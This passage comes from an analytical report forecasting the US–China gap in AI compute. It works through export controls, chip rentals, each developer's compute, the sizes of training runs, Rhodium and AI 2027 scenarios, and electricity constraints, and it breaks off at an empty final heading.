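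According to Reuters, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) buying and renting Nvidia chips in 2027, but may move up to half of that budget to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, though none of the three has settled on an amount. If Chinese chips cost twice as much for the same performance, Tencent would get a quarter less compute from the same budget by moving half of it.

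That assumes Tencent can get the chips. The sources told Reuters that Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. Three of the sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and one expects Tencent's overall spending to be lower in 2027 than in 2026. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

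This is more evidence that a shortage of chips holds down Chinese capex. It also makes the September forecasts for 2027 look too high, since Moody's and Rhodium made them before the rule. If Chinese capex stays at $139 billion in 2027 and American companies spend $1 trillion, American companies will spend 7.2 times as much, compared with the 5.2 to 6.1 times that those forecasts implied.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

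The main argument against the controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia. Those customers bring revenue for new factories, and their engineers can help fix the chips' software. For example, much of the money Tencent takes away from Nvidia may go to Huawei and to Enflame, a chipmaker Tencent backs. James (2026) argues in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips already dominated the market.

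IFP replies that Chinese chipmakers are short of manufacturing equipment, because the United States and its allies restrict its export, and not short of customers. In 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced logic dies, after adjusting for quality. Chinese factories also discarded a larger share of their dies. If 12.5 percent of Chinese dies work and 60 percent of American ones do, the gap in working dies is about 175-fold. IFP expected a 70-fold gap in memory in 2026. Another large order from Tencent would not relieve the shortage of logic dies or memory in the short run.

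The Chinese designers raised their prices in September, before the remote access rule, and this supports the reply. Companies that struggled to find buyers could not have charged so much more. When demand already exceeds what the factories can make, further demand mostly raises prices.

IFP also argued that Beijing would reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington did, so selling American chips would do little to slow Huawei. The H200 was a fairly good test of this, because Washington offered a chip better than anything China could make and Beijing kept nearly all of them out of the mainland. But the same episode counts against IFP's expectation that Chinese companies would buy H200s in large numbers, and its view that Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be short-lived or limited if Beijing cared about falling further behind. McGuire thought the earlier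 refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing then got an offer of better chips and still refused most of them, which suggests it is willing to give up compute now to build its own industry.

IFP's argument is stronger for forecasts that end in 2027, because new factories take years to build and equip. The case for self-reliance gets stronger over a longer period, because higher prices give Huawei and its suppliers more money to expand, and the controls give Chinese equipment makers the same captive market that they give chip designers. A forecast for 2030 that treats the equipment shortage as permanent assumes that those companies will fail.

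## Estimating what one developer can use for training

Pilz and Khan project that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 1.8 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2026. They expect Seed, ByteDance's AI research arm, to have 350,000 and DeepSeek 35,000. OpenAI would then have about 5 times as much compute as Seed and 51 times as much as DeepSeek. The ratio of US to Chinese compute, counted by the home country of the chips' users, is 8.1.

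The gap between OpenAI and Seed is smaller than the national gap because Seed has a larger share of its country's compute. Seed has 17.5 percent of the 2 million B300-equivalents that Chinese companies use, while OpenAI has about 11 percent of the 16.2 million that American companies use. American companies therefore use 8.1 times as much compute as Chinese companies, but OpenAI has about 5.1 times as much as Seed (8.1 × 11.1 ÷ 17.5).

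The estimate for Seed is very uncertain. Pilz and Khan's interval runs from 180,000 to 690,000 B300-equivalents, which puts the gap between a factor of 2.6 and a factor of 10. Parrack's estimate of 3.5 for the leading laboratories falls within that range. The figure for OpenAI may be too low. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives reasons to expect OpenAI's compute to more than triple during 2026, which would take it above 2.1 million B300-equivalents. If it quadrupled, as it did in each of the two previous years, OpenAI would have 2.8 million, 8 times the estimate for Seed.

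### How compute is divided among developers

Much of the world's AI compute is used for work unrelated to frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, weighted by performance. The rest probably went to cloud customers, smaller developers and recommender systems, among others. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

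| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its AI lab probably had slightly less than OpenAI. About half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud business.

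A leading developer's compute can also grow faster than its country's if the developer takes a bigger share. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, their compute grows a third faster than the world's, so their combined share doubles in two and a half years.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so China has no comparable breakdown. Funding probably explains part of the difference between Seed and DeepSeek. ByteDance can pay for Seed's chips with money from its other businesses, but independent developers need investors. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times as much.

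### AI 2027's single Chinese project

In April 2025, Dean predicted that compute would become much more concentrated in both the US and China. The world would have 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and the two or three largest American developers would each use 15 to 20 percent of that total. The share used by OpenAI, which Dean assumed would lead, would rise from 5 percent to 20 percent.

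Dean forecast that China would keep a roughly constant 12 to 13 percent of world compute but increase the share of it used to develop advanced AI to 90 percent. (Dean gives the starting share as 20 percent in one passage and 40 percent in another.) China would also combine this work into a single national project with 12 percent of the world's compute, the same as Dean expected for xAI and less than Google's 16 percent. OpenAI would have only 1.7 times as much compute as the Chinese project, although the US as a whole would have nearly 6 times as much as China.

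The US half of this forecast has been fairly accurate. Dean's figures imply that the leading company would use about 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million. They imply 5.3 million for April 2026 to March 2027, while Pilz and Khan's projection for the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 4.5 million.

The Chinese half has much less support. The AI Futures Project expected centralisation to begin in 2026 and be nearly complete by 2027, but in early December 2026 there is no clear public sign that it has begun. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are deciding separately how much of their budgets to move to Chinese chips. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, calls the competition among Chinese AI companies brutal. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, which would also make a national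 project to build it less likely.

The closest thing to pooling is China's $295 billion state plan for data centres. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as a national computing grid that would run mostly on Chinese chips. A grid can let many customers use scattered data centres without giving any of them enough connected chips for a frontier training run. CSIS describes a similar network that China launched in 2022, with a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. That target equals 150,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or 300,000 at their 16-bit speed, while OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

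Centralisation could be under way without public evidence of it. CSIS expects China to hide large clusters, perhaps at aluminium smelters whose electricity use would disguise them, and thinks the United States might discover major advances one to two years late. Centralisation may instead be behind schedule. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that AI progress was running at 58 to 66 percent of the scenario's pace. If Beijing's decision depends on that progress, a start in mid-2026 would slip to about the spring of 2027.

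If China pooled two-thirds of the compute its companies use, as the AI Futures Project assumed, the pooled effort would have 1.33 million B300-equivalents, and OpenAI's advantage would shrink from 5.1 times to 1.4 times. But a third of the Chinese total comes from chips rented abroad, which Beijing cannot reassign. Pooling two-thirds of the remainder would give 890,000 B300-equivalents and leave OpenAI with 2.0 times as much.

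### How much of a developer's compute goes to training

OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and serving users, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D that year and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60 percent on R&D, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI.

Most R&D compute does not go into the training runs that produce finished models. Developers also use it to test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong:

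| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If half of OpenAI's compute spending goes to R&D and a tenth of that goes to final training runs, those runs take about 5 percent of the total. This estimate combines a 2025 figure with a 2024 one. Final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

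Dean assumed that OpenAI would spend 40 percent of its compute on training runs in 2025 and 2026, eight times Epoch AI's figure. The figures differ partly because Dean counts all training, while Epoch AI counts only the final runs of released models. But Dean also assumed that research experiments would use just 5 or 6 percent, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that exploration takes most of the R&D budget.

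### How well the chips are connected

The chips in a training run work on different parts of the same calculation and have to exchange results constantly. If the links between them are slow, the chips are idle much of the time. A developer with a million chips spread across twenty data centres may therefore not be able to use all of them for one run.

In 2024 OpenAI rented computing power from at least three cloud companies. Its largest cluster had about 100,000 H100s, and Dean thought the companies' data centres were probably not connected well enough for a training run larger than that cluster could handle. A developer may not use even a single cluster entirely for one model. Meta had a cluster of that size, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s, as Epoch AI notes.

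Chinese developers have smaller known data centres than US developers and slower links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre at 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger may not be China's largest, however. A Chinese-designed network for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of NVLink, Nvidia's equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of the 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024.

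CSIS points out that Chinese developers are reportedly already training models across several data centres. If they can do this efficiently, having smaller sites will matter less, but CSIS says doing it efficiently would require breakthroughs in training methods that let chips keep working without waiting for each other's results.

### Converting chips into training FLOP

The size of a training run follows from five numbers:

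Training FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds × share of chips used for the run

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Dean's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 can be used to check the formula. Each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ 16-bit calculations per second, so a run on 100,000 of them at 30 percent utilisation for four months (10.5 million seconds) comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

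The estimate for the end of 2026 assumes that each developer uses a fifth of its chips for one 90-day run. That is 5 percent of a year's compute, the same share as in the estimate for OpenAI's final runs. A B300 chip does about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations per second.

| | OpenAI | ByteDance's Seed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips (B300-equivalents) | 1.8 million | 350,000 |
| Peak speed per chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
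| Utilisation | 30% | 30% |
| Length of run | 7.8 million seconds | 7.8 million seconds |
| Share of chips used | 20% | 20% |
| Size of run | 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

With the same assumptions for both developers, the ratio between the runs is just the ratio between their chips, 5.1. Using Dean's 40 percent for a whole year would make both runs eight times as large without changing the ratio. Halving the speed, for training in 16 bits, would not change it either. Only differences between the developers matter:

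| Chinese developer's run | Size in FLOP | OpenAI's run divided by this |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, 20% of chips, 20% utilisation | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.7 |
| Seed, 50% of chips | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 |
| Seed, all its chips | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek, all its chips | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| Pooled national project, 20% of chips | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 |

Seed's utilisation could plausibly be lower than OpenAI's, because its chips are probably more varied and spread over more places. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for the first and usually longest stage of training. If OpenAI achieved 35 percent and Seed 15 percent, the ratio would be 12.

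Utilisation is even lower in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of at most 20 percent for this stage, because the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts. Dean expected this and other late-stage training to take 60 percent of training compute in 2026 and 95 percent by the end of 2027, so the 30 percent utilisation in the table is probably optimistic for both developers. The shift should help Chinese developers a little, though, because generating attempts is a form of inference, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and they are less far behind in memory bandwidth than in calculating speed.

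### Whether enough compute for one run is enough

CSIS argued that one well-supplied laboratory would be enough for China to keep up. At the time, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 GPUs. CSIS judged that China could already build clusters of that size and might follow American developers to clusters of 300,000, 500,000 or even a million GPUs.

The calculation above partly supports this. Seed could match OpenAI's training run by using every chip it has for 90 days, but it would have to stop serving users and running experiments during that time.

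The trouble is that a developer also has to find out what to train. OpenAI's hypothetical run uses as much compute as 90,000 B300s provide in a year. Dividing that by each developer's share for final runs gives the total R&D compute needed to support such a run:

| Final run's share of R&D | R&D compute needed (B300-equivalents for a year) |
|---|---|
| 9.6%, as at OpenAI | 940,000 |
| 12.3%, as at Z.ai | 730,000 |
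| 22.6%, as at MiniMax | 400,000 |

Seed's 350,000 would not be enough even at MiniMax's ratio and with none set aside for serving users. With 690,000, the top of Pilz and Khan's interval, Seed would have enough at MiniMax's ratio but not at the other two. DeepSeek would need more than two and a half years for the training run alone, even using all its chips. A pooled project with 1.33 million would have enough at all three ratios, but one limited to the 890,000 inside China would fall slightly short at OpenAI's.

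CSIS's case is stronger if followers can skip most of the experiments. They can read published research, study how a rival's model behaves or train on its outputs. MiniMax's high ratio fits this explanation, since Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai's ratio is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's drops to about 12 percent if the calculation leaves out its video models. Epoch AI regards the evidence as inconclusive.

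Developers that follow the frontier may also need a smaller training run. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens*, reports that Chinese laboratories are narrowing the gap with American ones by being more efficient. US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for the narrowing gap. A developer that only wants to match last year's frontier needs far less than the table shows. OpenAI's ratio is the better guide for a developer that wants to lead, because it has nobody to copy.

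Demand for compute outside training is also growing quickly. Dean expected research experiments to take 35 percent of a leading developer's compute by late 2027, up from 6 percent in 2026, because AI systems would be proposing more ideas to test. In an early sign of this, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that users' demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about 10-fold a year, while supply is growing 3- to 4-fold.

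Chinese developers can use less of their compute for inference by publishing their models' weights, as DeepSeek does, so that other companies run the models on their own chips. But they then give up some of the revenue that could pay for more compute.

CSIS's estimate of how many chips China could gather also looks high. Its total of 4.6 million AI chips for China at the end of 2025 counts every chip equally and includes 1.9 million H20s and similar models, but 100,000 H20s would calculate only as fast as 15,000 H100s. Another 1.9 million were Huawei chips made in 2024 and 2025, although Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made only 800,000 in 2025.

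CSIS expects the strategy to fail eventually, because a single frontier model could need millions of GPUs by 2030. It may fail sooner, because the hypothetical OpenAI run already uses the equivalent of 900,000 H100s, slightly more than Seed's entire stock.

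## Testing which assumptions change the result

Suppose the United States has 8 units of compute and China has 1, and both double their totals in a year. The United States adds 8 units, China adds 1, and the gap stays at 8 (16 ÷ 2). Now change one country's additions and leave everything else alone:

- If the United States adds half as much, the gap falls to 6 (12 ÷ 2).
- If China adds twice as much, the gap falls to 5.3 (16 ÷ 3).
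- If China adds half as much, the gap rises to 10.7 (16 ÷ 1.5).

The effect of a one-year drop in chip purchases depends on how much of a country's compute is new. If compute doubles in a year, half of it is new at the end of that year, so a 10 percent cut in purchases leaves the country with 5 percent less compute than it would otherwise have had. Halving American purchases would take an extraordinary crash, and it would narrow the gap with China by only a quarter, because the chips from earlier years would still be running.

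Several bad years in a row have a different effect. The table below continues the same example for three years. Without any change, the United States would add 8, 16 and 32 units and China would add 1, 2 and 4, so the gap would stay at a factor of 8.

| Change | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US additions halve in the first year only | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| US additions halve every year | 6 | 5 | 4.5 |
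| Chinese additions double in the first year only | 5.3 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Chinese additions double every year | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Chinese additions halve in the first year only | 10.7 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Chinese additions halve every year | 10.7 | 12.8 | 14.2 |

The effect of a single shock fades as later, larger purchases come to outweigh it. If the shock lasts, it keeps pushing the gap from its starting value of 8 towards 4 or 16. A forecaster can therefore misjudge one year's capex quite badly and still be roughly right two years later, but misjudging the trend leads to a much larger error.

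Spending shocks will also matter less as growth slows. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that growth in the world's AI compute will slow from a factor of about 2.2 a year now to 1.25 by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines, which print the most advanced chips. When compute grows by a factor of 2.2, 55 percent of the compute in place at the end of the year is new, so halving a country's purchases reduces its total by 27 percent. At 1.25, only 20 percent is new and the reduction is 10 percent.

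### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, tests two scenarios for American policy. In the first, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through US hyperscalers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Each scenario has one version with slow growth in Chinese chip production and one with fast growth.

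| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese output | 2030, strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US hyperscalers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The gap peaks at 7x in 2027 and then narrows. Rhodium also says that strict enforcement doubles the gap "from 6x to 12x in 2027", but the 6x is the starting point. In 2027, the gap is therefore 12x under strict enforcement and 7x under the other policy.

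Rhodium's scenarios define the gap as the installed base in the United States divided by the compute available to Chinese firms anywhere. A chip in Texas that ByteDance rents would therefore count on both sides, and a chip in Norway that OpenAI rents would count on neither. In Pilz and Khan's figures for the end of 2026, there is 11 times as much compute in the United States as in China, and Chinese companies use about 1.33 million B300-equivalents in China and 2 million in total. By Rhodium's definition, the gap is then 11 × 1.33 ÷ 2, or 7.3, somewhat above Rhodium's 6. Without the rented chips, it is 11, close to Rhodium's 12.

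Chinese output seems to matter far more under strict enforcement, where it moves the 2030 gap from 17 to 5, than with rentals, where it moves the gap from 5 to 3. Turning the ratios upside down gives a different picture:

| Chinese compute as a share of US compute, 2030 | Weak Chinese output | Strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through US hyperscalers | 20% | 33% |
| Strict enforcement | 6% | 20% |

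In Rhodium's scenarios for 2030, strong Chinese output and access to foreign chips are about equally important. Strong output adds 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy, and so does access. This is hard to see in the ratio because the same amount of extra compute changes it much more when China has little to begin with. In 2027, access adds about 6 points, and Rhodium gives no separate figures for Chinese output because new factories could not change much by then.

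The strong-output version looks hard to achieve. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If Nvidia made no more than that in 2029 and 2030, and US customers got three-quarters, the United States would add 225 million in three years. Fourteen percent of that is about 32 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic case where China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would make only about 1 million in 2028. Huawei would therefore struggle to reach 32 million over the three years even at the top of the range, and other Chinese designers would have to supply much of the rest. Unless Rhodium expects the United States to add far fewer chips, a gap of 5 under strict enforcement is near the best that China could do.

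Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies. It expects that fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in which White House advisers have influence will keep Washington from committing to either.

### What matters most up to 2028

Pilz and Khan's figures also allow a rough ranking for the end of 2027. Suppose the compute that each country's companies use doubles during the year, to 32.4 million B300-equivalents for American companies and 4 million for Chinese ones, who still rent a third of theirs abroad. The gap stays at 8.1 unless something else changes:

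| Change during 2027 | Gap at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies lose all their rented chips | 12.2 |
| American companies add a quarter more | 9.1 |
| Huawei makes an extra 880,000 H100-equivalents, its whole 2026 output | 7.4 |
| American companies add a quarter less | 7.1 |
| Smugglers bring in an extra 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 7.0 |
| Nvidia sells China an extra 4.5 million H200s | 5.6 |

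Varying the assumption about access to foreign chips gives a gap anywhere from 5.6 to 12.2, a wider range than any plausible error in American capex would produce. The changes in the table are not equally likely. Beijing has let in very few H200s, so 4.5 million in a year is very unlikely, while the November rule on remote access makes a large loss of rented chips quite likely. The smuggling figure is Epoch AI's high estimate for everything smuggled through 2025, so it is high for a single year.

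American capex has the second-largest effect on the result. It matters most in forecasts for the next year or two, while purchases are large compared with the existing stock, and in forecasts that hold China's chip supply fixed, since Chinese supply then can't offset a change in American spending. Moody's expects American capex to reach $1 trillion in 2027. A quarter less would be $750 billion, slightly below this year's total. Spending would fall that far only in an investment slump, and the slump would have to last for the gap between the two countries to narrow much.

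The effect of Chinese capex on the forecast is harder to judge because it depends on chip supply. If chips are scarce, a bigger budget mostly raises their price, so capex becomes important only when there are more chips to buy.

### How AI 2027's shares compare with later counts

The AI 2027 forecasts from April 2025 can help check this ranking, provided each forecast is compared with a count of the same thing. Dean gave China's share of compute by owner and by user. The owner figures cover only ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and leave out smuggled chips. The user figures cover all Chinese companies and include about half of the compute in "the rest of the world", because Dean thought Chinese companies were renting or smuggling that much from places such as Malaysia and Singapore.

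| What is counted | AI 2027 forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of world compute, by owner | 9% at the end of 2024, 8% at the end of 2027 | Just over 5% at the end of 2025, all Chinese companies (Epoch AI) |
| China's share of world compute, by user | 14% at the end of 2024, 13% at the end of 2027 | At most 11% at the end of 2026 (from Pilz and Khan) |
| Compute gap, by location | 5 through 2027 | About 11 at the end of 2026 (Pilz and Khan) |
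| World total, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million (Epoch AI) |
| World total, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | More than 45 million (from Pilz and Khan) |

The 11 percent and the 45 million both come from counting only American and Chinese users, who have about 45.5 million H100-equivalents between them. Chinese companies use 5 million of these, or 11 percent. Counting users elsewhere would raise the world total and lower China's share.

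AI 2027 overestimated China's share on all three counts. Its forecast of 13 percent by user looks wrong by a factor of more than two when compared with Epoch AI's 5 percent by owner, but most of that difference comes from rented and smuggled chips. The forecast looks fairly accurate if the comparison uses Epoch AI's figure in gigawatts, which is about 11.5 percent.

Dean's forecast was about right for China's compute but too low for America's. His figures give China 13 percent of 40 million H100-equivalents, or 5.2 million, almost exactly what Pilz and Khan expect Chinese companies to be using at the end of 2026. Dean's figures imply about 30 million for American users, whereas Pilz and Khan expect 40.5 million. China's share is smaller than Dean expected because American companies have over a third more compute than he forecast.

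American capex was the biggest source of error in Dean's forecast. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the year's total at almost $1 trillion. Compute did not exceed the forecast by nearly as much as spending did, which fits the evidence that American companies are paying more for each H100-equivalent than Dean expected. Access to foreign chips could have moved the gap further, but until November 2026 Washington and Beijing between them kept that access close to what Dean had assumed.

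Epoch AI's July 2025 forecast that China was not about to overtake on compute has held up better. Epoch AI made it when the best Western chip was only 3 times as fast as the best Chinese one. It now estimates that the best Western chip is about 7 times as fast, and expects 17.5 times in 2027. Part of the increase comes from measuring speed at 4-bit precision, where Nvidia's newest chips do especially well.

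### Forecasts to 2031 and 2035

Forecasts for years after about 2028 depend less on which foreign chips China can get and more on what its own factories can make. Published forecasts for those years disagree widely.

*Europe 2031* forecasts that China's share of world compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. The United States would then have about 69 percent, or 4.6 times as much. But gigawatts overstate China's share of computing power. China now has 11.5 percent of the world's compute in gigawatts but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt of Chinese compute does about 40 percent as much as a gigawatt elsewhere. If that ratio holds, 15 percent of the gigawatts in 2031 would be under 7 percent of the computing power, and the United States would have about 11 times as much as China. The gap would be wider if Nvidia's chips keep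 improving faster than Huawei's.

The rise to 15 percent would also require China to expand its capacity sixteenfold, from 3.5 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 56 in 2031, because world capacity is forecast to grow from about 30 gigawatts to 373 over the same period. *Europe 2031* takes the 15 percent from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project and bases much of its world total on Dean's forecast, so agreement between these forecasts is weak evidence for either.

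Bernstein, an investment research firm, has made the most favourable forecast for China. AllMind's summary of the research, *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, puts China's AI compute at about 5 zettaFLOPS (5,000 exaflops) and the United States' at about 35. At the H100's 8-bit speed, those are 2.5 million and 17.5 million H100-equivalents, which fits other counts for the end of 2025. Bernstein estimates that China could match US compute by 2035, or have more than three times as much if the United States runs short of electricity.

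To close a sevenfold gap in ten years, China's compute has to grow about a fifth faster than America's every year. Chinese chip production makes this difficult. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes about one-seventh as much compute as Nvidia made in 2028. If annual American additions stay at Nvidia's 2028 level, chips last five years and China relies on its own chips, Chinese output would have to grow by about 74 percent a year for five years for the two countries' stocks to be equal at the end of 2035. China would then be making more than twice as much compute a year as the United States.

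The cost is unclear too. Bernstein mentions nearly $1 trillion of Chinese spending on AI data centres. If that is the total up to 2035, it averages about $100 billion a year, less than Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend in 2026. American companies may spend nearly $1 trillion in 2027 alone. Parity would make more sense if China were spending that much a year by about 2035. Bernstein also assumes that Chinese chips will go from about 25 percent as efficient as American ones now to more than 50 percent by 2035.

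In another report, from March 2026, Bernstein says that "the US is clearly adding more compute, and China is not close". The two claims are compatible, since this one describes current additions and the other describes the total stock nine years from now. But much has to change for both to hold, and Bernstein relies most on a change in electricity.

### Electricity

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy and the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. Bernstein puts China's new generating capacity at more than 500 gigawatts a year. Much of that is wind and solar, which produce well below their rated power on average, but the total is still far more than AI needs. A very optimistic year of Huawei's production, 15 million H100-equivalents, would need about 37 gigawatts at the efficiency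 Epoch AI projects for Huawei's Horinger site in early 2028. That is less than a tenth of the capacity China adds in a year.

The margin is thinner in the United States. Dean expected American AI data centres to use 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. But Dean also expected that capacity to grow by only about 70 gigawatts between April 2025 and the end of 2027, so AI would take well over half of the increase. In *Europe 2031*, the total for American AI in 2031 is about 257 gigawatts, nearly a fifth of the capacity Dean projected for 2027.

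Cheap power is a smaller advantage for China than it seems, though strategists cited by Fortune (2026) in March gave it as one reason to think that China is better placed for AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that electricity normally costs less than 10 percent of its revenue in the United States. Doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner $441 million over the life of the site, while opening a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the site's value.

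The model compares the returns on a data centre in ten countries and shows how sensitive a country's rank is to delay. The United States, which takes an average of 24 months to go from project approval to running chips, ranks second behind the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay would drop it to fifth, while building nine months faster would move it to first. The model does not predict a compute gap, because it excludes China and gives its results in dollars.

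In the opening example, if every new American data centre opened a year late, the United States would still have 8 units after one year while China had 2. The gap would fall from 8 times to 4 times and stay there for as long as both countries kept doubling. Halving American purchases forever would narrow the gap by the same amount, but in this case the companies would have bought every chip. If compute grew 1.25 times a year instead, the same delay would narrow the gap by only a fifth. Slow grid connections therefore threaten the American lead most now, while compute is growing fast, and an outright shortage of power becomes the bigger concern around 2030, as total compute rises.

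A US power shortage would change a forecast that counts compute by location more than one that counts it by user. If the United States could power only half of its 257 gigawatts in 2031, the gap by location would fall from 4.6 times to 2.3 times in gigawatts, or from about 11 times to a little under 6 times in H100-equivalents. The gap by user would fall much less, because American companies would probably put many of the other chips in the Gulf, Canada or Europe. For China to pull ahead by user, the power shortage would have to affect America's partners as well, or China would have to get the chips.

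### Inputs that move together

Each test so far changes one input and holds the others fixed. This is convenient for ranking assumptions, but it doesn't set the outer limits of a forecast well because the inputs affect one another.

American purchases and Chinese access are one example. According to *Europe 2031*, chipmakers are already producing at close to full capacity, wherever the chips end up. So if American companies halved their purchases in the opening example, 4 units of chips would be available to other buyers. If Chinese companies bought or rented just 1 of them, the gap would fall to 4 (12 ÷ 3). Under strict enforcement, none would reach China, and the gap would fall only to 6. A drop in American purchases therefore reduces the lead about twice as much if the controls are weak.

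Memory and chip quality also interact. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output of computing power in 2028 will be a hundred times Huawei's if Huawei has only Chinese memory. That is an 11-fold gap in memory multiplied by a 9-fold gap in compute per gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could give it that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, Epoch AI estimates that its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Improving only the chips would leave the 11-fold gap in memory. Similarly, in McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, increasing only the number of Huawei's chips a hundredfold by 2027 would still leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output.

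Catching up looks impossible in each test, and it would require both improvements. A forecaster who multiplied their effects together would be too optimistic about China, because the improvements are not independent. To get more compute from each gigabyte of memory, Huawei needs more logic silicon per chip, and Epoch AI warns that SMIC's wafer output could then become the limit.

For policy, the most important assumption is how the controls affect Chinese production. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance faster. If they are right, strict enforcement should be paired with strong Chinese output in Rhodium's scenarios, and rentals with weak output. The 2030 gap is then 5 under both policies. If US policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese output grows, strict enforcement widens the 2030 gap from 5 to 17 when output is weak, or from 3 to 5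 when it is strong.

Rhodium Group expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance even if Washington doesn't commit to either policy, which favours the second view. The truth could easily lie between the two views. Even if Huang is right about 2030, the gap in 2027 would still be 12 with strict enforcement and 7 without it.

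## Translating a compute gap into a capability lead

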